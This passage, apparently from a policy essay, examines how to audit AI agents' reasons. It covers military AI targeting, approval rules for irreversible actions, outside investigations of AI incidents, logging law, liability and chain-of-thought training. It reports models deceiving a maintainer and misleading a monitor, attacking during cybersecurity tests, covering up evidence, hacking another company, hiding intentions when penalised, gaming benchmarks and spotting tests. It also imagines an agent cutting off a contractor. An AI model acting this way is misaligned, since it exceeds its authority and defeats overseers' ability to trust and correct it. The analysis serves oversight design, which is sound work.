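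In September a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had deliberately targeted the school building, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), the mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Stale intelligence could still have played a part, since someone can aim precisely at a building that an old file wrongly lists as military. Whether commanders took adequate steps to verify the target is a separate question, and the bypassed warnings are strong evidence that they did not.

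### What AI did in the Iran strikes

The American military planned strikes in the Iran war with Palantir's Maven Smart System, software that does hours or days of targeting work in minutes. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces used it to help hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's Claude was part of Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

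No public evidence establishes that any AI suggested the school. Semafor's sources blamed people. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026).

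Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems largely worked as programmed and that people may have been unable to keep up. That doesn't fully excuse the software's design, because its designers could have made it refuse to pass on a target with expired intelligence. AI could also have contributed through speed alone. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. At half an hour each, legal review would take 500 hours, enough to occupy about 21 lawyers for 24 hours straight. Staff had probably prepared many of the targets beforehand, which would have spread out the work but also given the intelligence more time to go out of date.

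### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Some legal scholars would have the agent do part of the legal review itself. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should obey a broad set of laws, including core constitutional and criminal law, even when their users order otherwise. A government that wants to break the law needs many people to help, and some may refuse. Agents that obeyed every order would remove that obstacle. The paper therefore proposes placing legal duties directly on agents, which would not require giving them rights.

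Older proposals relied on programmers to translate statutes into code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can read laws and reason about them. Kolt and colleagues also discuss compliance with law, as well as using lawyers' methods of interpretation to guide how AI systems reason.

The proposal would work best where the law and the facts are both clear, as with an order to forge a signature. It is harder to apply to the boat strikes. An agent that treated OLC opinions as authoritative would have helped with them, while one that relied on its own reading of the law might have refused. Someone has to decide in advance which interpretation the agent should follow, and people who distrust a government will not want that government to decide.

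Obeying the law also depends on getting the facts right. An agent that mistakes a school for a naval base, or a real company for part of an exercise, can break the law while trying to follow it. Even a law-following agent therefore needs someone else to check its facts.

### An agent that has to ask first

The utility could require its agent to file its reasons and wait for approval before any action that nobody can undo. The file could use the same form as the report after a cut-off, with some additions:

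- the exact action, and which of its effects would be permanent;
- the source of each important fact and the date someone last checked it;
- any evidence against acting;
- the latest time at which approval would still be useful, and what the agent will do if nobody answers.

The form includes dates because of Minab. If the agent relied on an eight-month-old list of the contractor's approved devices, the reviewer would see that a new phone might explain the log-ins. The form should not let the agent leave a date blank, or dismiss a warning about old data without naming a person who agreed to the dismissal.

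An agent's account can mislead a reviewer who reads nothing else, as it misled the AI monitor in the Mythos 5 incident. The reviewer should look up at least one decisive fact herself. At 02:10, she could have opened the roster, which takes a minute, and seen that the technician was on shift.

Review also takes time. Suppose the agent takes 2,000 actions a day and each review takes six minutes. If 1% of the actions need approval, review takes two hours a day. If 20% do, it takes 40 hours a day, enough work for five full-time reviewers. A single reviewer on an eight-hour shift would have 72 seconds for each file and would probably start approving them unread, as Pasquale feared Nevada's benefit referees would.

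Deeks answers the worry about delay by noting that governments rarely act too fast to write down their reasons. Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States took several weeks to begin military operations. This answer does not apply to an AI agent that may have to act in seconds. A second model could review the agent's request almost immediately at any hour and, like the fresh copies of Mythos 5 in Anthropic's investigation, would have no earlier actions to justify. But two similar models may share blind spots, and neither can discover that a roster is wrong by reading it more carefully. A second model is best used to reject weak requests, with a person approving any action that would cause permanent harm.

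The utility could set its rules by how far someone can reverse an action and how long it can wait:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Can it wait? | Suitable review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | Yes, in minutes | No | None beforehand |
| Cut off the whole contractor | Access can return, but the lost monitoring cannot | Usually for ten minutes | A person, while the one account stays suspended |
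| Delete the contractor's files | Only from a backup | Yes | A person, after checking the backup |
| Accuse the technician to the police | Not fully | Yes | A person, after speaking to the contractor |
| Stop a pump that is about to burst a main | Partly | No | A rule that engineers approved and tested beforehand |

The pump needs something closer to an Article 36 review than to advice on a single strike. Engineers would decide in advance which pressure readings justify stopping the pump and test that rule on old data. They would also have to review the rule whenever someone replaces a sensor, because approvals, like intelligence, can go out of date.

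If the reviewer approves all of the agent's first 500 requests, she may have stopped reading them, or the agent may be very careful. The utility could find out by occasionally sending her a practice request that relies on last month's roster and seeing whether she asks for the current one.

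## Who may examine the record and what follows from a bad reason

A practice request tests only the utility's own reviewer. The contractor would probably want an outsider to examine the agent's record, and would want consequences if the agent's reason was bad.

### What outsiders can see

By default, the contractor would see only the agent's note and could check it against little besides its own roster. A summary of the agent's reasoning might mention a milder option, but the contractor would need the full chain of thought to confirm that the agent never wrote about one.

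Models often leave out the most important consideration. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the UK AI Security Institute's replays and found that, among runs where the model went ahead with the attack, the share containing explicit reasoning about harm to real people ranged from 11% to 57%. An auditor could read the remaining runs in full and find no reason for accepting the harm. Under *State Farm*, a court could treat that as a failure to consider an important aspect of the problem.

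The institute had the full chain of thought for every model in that follow-up. It agreed with Anthropic that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, while a larger group read copies with sensitive information removed. Outside evaluators often get less access. Before release, METR (2026) had 10 business days to test Claude Mythos 5.1 with its reasoning visible, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft summary.

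METR thinks investigating an incident properly requires much more. According to The Decoder, METR wants outside researchers to be able to run every model involved, see complete transcripts or reconstruct the original environment, and interview staff. The researchers could then ask whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower first investigations to establish the basic facts sooner.

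### METR's agreement with Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that METR would independently investigate the four incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. The agreement covers transcripts from outside the incident period and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

The outside investigation helped before it began. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to give to METR, it found a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

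METR does not appear to have reported yet. On 5 December its home page featured its investigation of a different incident, in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but had nothing on the Claude incidents. Eight weeks from the September announcement had passed by then, though METR may have extended its work. The most detailed public accounts still come from Anthropic and the institute, each of which was investigating an incident in its own tests. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation against the text, but repeating its experiments would require access to the model.

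Reviewers' freedom to publish matters as much as their access, and Anthropic's terms have varied. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto or redact it, though Anthropic did neither. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's and would publish its own risk assessments.

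A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), describes more of the October terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic gave up its veto and can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

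A company with broader redaction rights can remove most of what a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much they have to take on trust. Readers of a government letter that simply calls a bombing campaign proportionate do not know this.

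Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks, but those examiners have legal powers, while METR works by invitation. Anthropic wants its evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially. That removes the most obvious conflicts of interest, but an evaluator that hopes to investigate the next incident still has a motive to be lenient about the current one. The contractor would do better to negotiate a right to an outside investigation before it connects to the utility's network.

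### What the law makes companies keep and report

Several sets of rules require organisations to keep or disclose information about AI systems without being asked, but most cover what happened and leave out the reasons.

| Rule | Who must act | What they must keep or report | Does it require the reasons for an action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | The provider of a high-risk system | Automatic logs of events, kept for at least six months | No |
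| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | The logs under its control, kept for at least six months | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The provider | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days | No, though the provider must investigate |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | No, only why the incident qualifies as one |
| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | An explanation for the person affected | Yes |

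For the systems listed in Annex III of the AI Act, the duties in Articles 12, 19 and 26 start on 2 December 2027. Article 73 is outside the postponed chapter, so it appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. As with Article 86, however, there is a dispute about whether any of these systems yet counts as high-risk.

Article 12 requires logs that help to identify risks and monitor the system. It does not mention a chain of thought, so a provider could probably comply by recording each action and its time. The utility's log would then show that the agent closed all of the contractor's accounts at 02:10, but not whether it had considered closing only one. The six-month legal minimum for keeping logs is also short. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and the company found it in August. A firm that kept its logs for only six months could have deleted the evidence by then.

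Article 73 sets a two-day deadline to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Losing monitoring at two pumping stations for five hours would not qualify. The utility's agent may fall outside all these duties, because under the Act's preamble, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components of critical infrastructure.

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a developer to describe a critical safety incident and explain why it meets the legal definition. This explanation justifies filing the report but doesn't address why the model acted. The definition is also narrow. It covers, for example, deaths and injuries from a loss of control, and models that deceive their own developer in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Mythos 5's attempt to deceive an open-source maintainer would probably not count, since the maintainer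 was an outsider and nobody was hurt.

Canada's directive comes closest to requiring operative reasons. A department must explain how and why it reached a decision, including the principal factors. But the directive covers only administrative decisions by the federal government, so a water utility need not follow it. A department could also still satisfy a reader with a fluent but inaccurate paragraph from a language model.

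A legal duty to keep records also assumes that the records are reliable. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR's *Updates* summarises its advice to treat the tools that record these systems' actions as critical to security. Two researchers, one from METR, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. The utility should keep its logs where the agent has no write permission.

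### Who has to prove what

Even a complete record may not establish why the agent acted, so someone has to decide who loses when the evidence is unclear. The law offers several ways to decide this and to determine what follows from a bad reason.

| Approach | Legal example | Result in the utility case |
|---|---|---|
| Presume that the stated reason is honest | American courts reviewing officials | The contractor must find evidence of the backlog in files that the utility holds |
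| Make the acting party prove its case | The oil platforms judgment | The utility must prove the threat, and a missing log counts against it |
| Draw an inference from silence | The missing American report in the Nicaragua case | A missing chain of thought makes the note less believable but does not settle the matter |
| Annul the decision | *Chenery* | The contractor gets its access back, if the utility has not already restored it |
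| Do nothing | Most self-defence reports to the Security Council | The agent keeps its permissions and may do the same tomorrow |

The utility should have to prove its case, mainly because it controls the evidence. It chose the supplier, wrote the instructions and can re-run the agent, while the contractor has only a roster and a telephone. The institute's recommendation for tests supports this. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

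European product law already shifts part of the burden similarly. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If an injured person makes a plausible claim, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. Only human beings can claim under the directive, so the contractor could not use this rule, but the utility and the contractor could write a similar one into their agreement.

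If the utility had to prove an attack every time its agent suspended an account, it might switch the agent off and miss real intruders. The burden of proof should therefore grow with the harm the agent's action causes. A few odd log-ins could be enough to justify suspending one account for ten minutes, while a total cut-off should require the utility to produce the logs, the full chain of thought and a set of replays.

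The penalty for a missing record should be at least as severe as the penalty for a bad reason. Otherwise a company that expects an embarrassing chain of thought would be better off renting a model that hides it. If a utility could have bought a model with readable reasoning and chose not to, the resulting doubt should count against the utility.

### Who answers for the agent

Annulling a decision works well for a refused licence but badly for a cut-off that ended at 07:10. The remaining remedies are compensating the contractor and changing the agent or how people use it. The agent has no money, so someone else has to pay the compensation.

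In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada had argued, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed. The same approach is the sensible starting point for the utility. The contractor dealt with the utility and should be able to claim from it, and the utility can then try to recover the money from its supplier.

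The 2026 incidents illustrate why that second dispute is harder. According to The Record, they raised questions among policymakers about liability and disclosure standards. UK AISI accepted that it had lacked monitoring designed to catch such behaviour as it happened. In a number of runs, a mistake in the institute's instructions had also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. But in some runs the agent had everything it needed for the intended solution and misbehaved anyway, so the institute's mistakes cannot fully excuse the model that Anthropic trained.

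Replays can help divide the blame between developer, deployer and user. If deleting the 03:00 deadline stops the cut-off, the bad reason came largely from the utility's instructions. If the agent cuts off contractors under every sensible set of instructions, the supplier's model is the more likely cause. If it does so only when a night supervisor has typed "cut them all off", the supervisor made the decision, and the utility should ask why one person could give that order. Often two of these causes will together produce the cut-off, and the parties will have to share the cost.

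The utility can restrict the agent's permissions before that argument ends. When the institute discovered its incident, it stopped all related evaluations and disabled internal access to its most capable models. The utility could take the milder step of removing its agent's power to cut off a whole contractor while still letting it suspend single accounts. If replays then suggested that the model itself was the cause, the utility could change supplier or end the deployment.

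Restoring a permission should also require evidence. Suppose the engineer replays 50 cases in which suspending one account was enough, and the agent never chooses a total cut-off. Its true rate of wrongful cut-offs could still be 6%, because an agent with that rate would pass all 50 cases about one time in twenty (0.94⁵⁰ ≈ 0.045). At sixty such decisions a year, that rate would mean three or four wrongful cut-offs. To rule out a rate of 1%, the engineer would need several hundred replays without a wrongful cut-off, and she would have to hope that the agent did not recognise them as tests.

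### Reasons trained to pass the audit

All these consequences give developers a motive to make rationales look better. Developers can do this more directly than a government department can, because they can train a model to give whatever explanations auditors accept. The model could learn to write more careful notes without changing its behaviour.

OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its chain of thought could teach it to hide those intentions while it continued to misbehave. Outsiders would struggle to notice this. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. She also thinks talk of auditing AI companies has run ahead of the science, since there are no settled methods for measuring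 whether a model might try to undermine human control.

The usual reply is that the training reward should not depend on the reasoning that auditors read. A developer would reward or penalise what the model does and ignore its written reasoning, so that the model has less incentive to disguise its reasons. This is difficult in practice. Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that a technical error had given the software that calculates rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. Selection can have a similar effect without any error. If a supplier trains ten versions of an agent and sells the one with the best audit results, the audit has shaped the reasoning even though no reward depended on it.

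The rule also makes biased reasoning like Mythos 5's harder to correct. Because the developer cannot penalise the bad arguments directly, it has to change the behaviour by other means, such as exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It then has to check that the reasoning has improved too. The developer also has to tolerate a chain of thought that may be rude, confused or full of confidential details, which gives it a reason to show customers only a summary. The rule therefore makes the full text better evidence but makes companies less willing to hand it over. Giving access to a small group of outside auditors, like the arrangement between the institute and Anthropic, is a reasonable compromise.

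The rule need not cover the agent's final note. Pres and colleagues propose training a model to write notes that correctly predict its behaviour when the evidence changes, which could make the notes more faithful. Training it to write notes that please a reader would be harmful. The utility could ask its supplier which kind of training it used, and whether any reward had depended on the chain of thought, even by accident.
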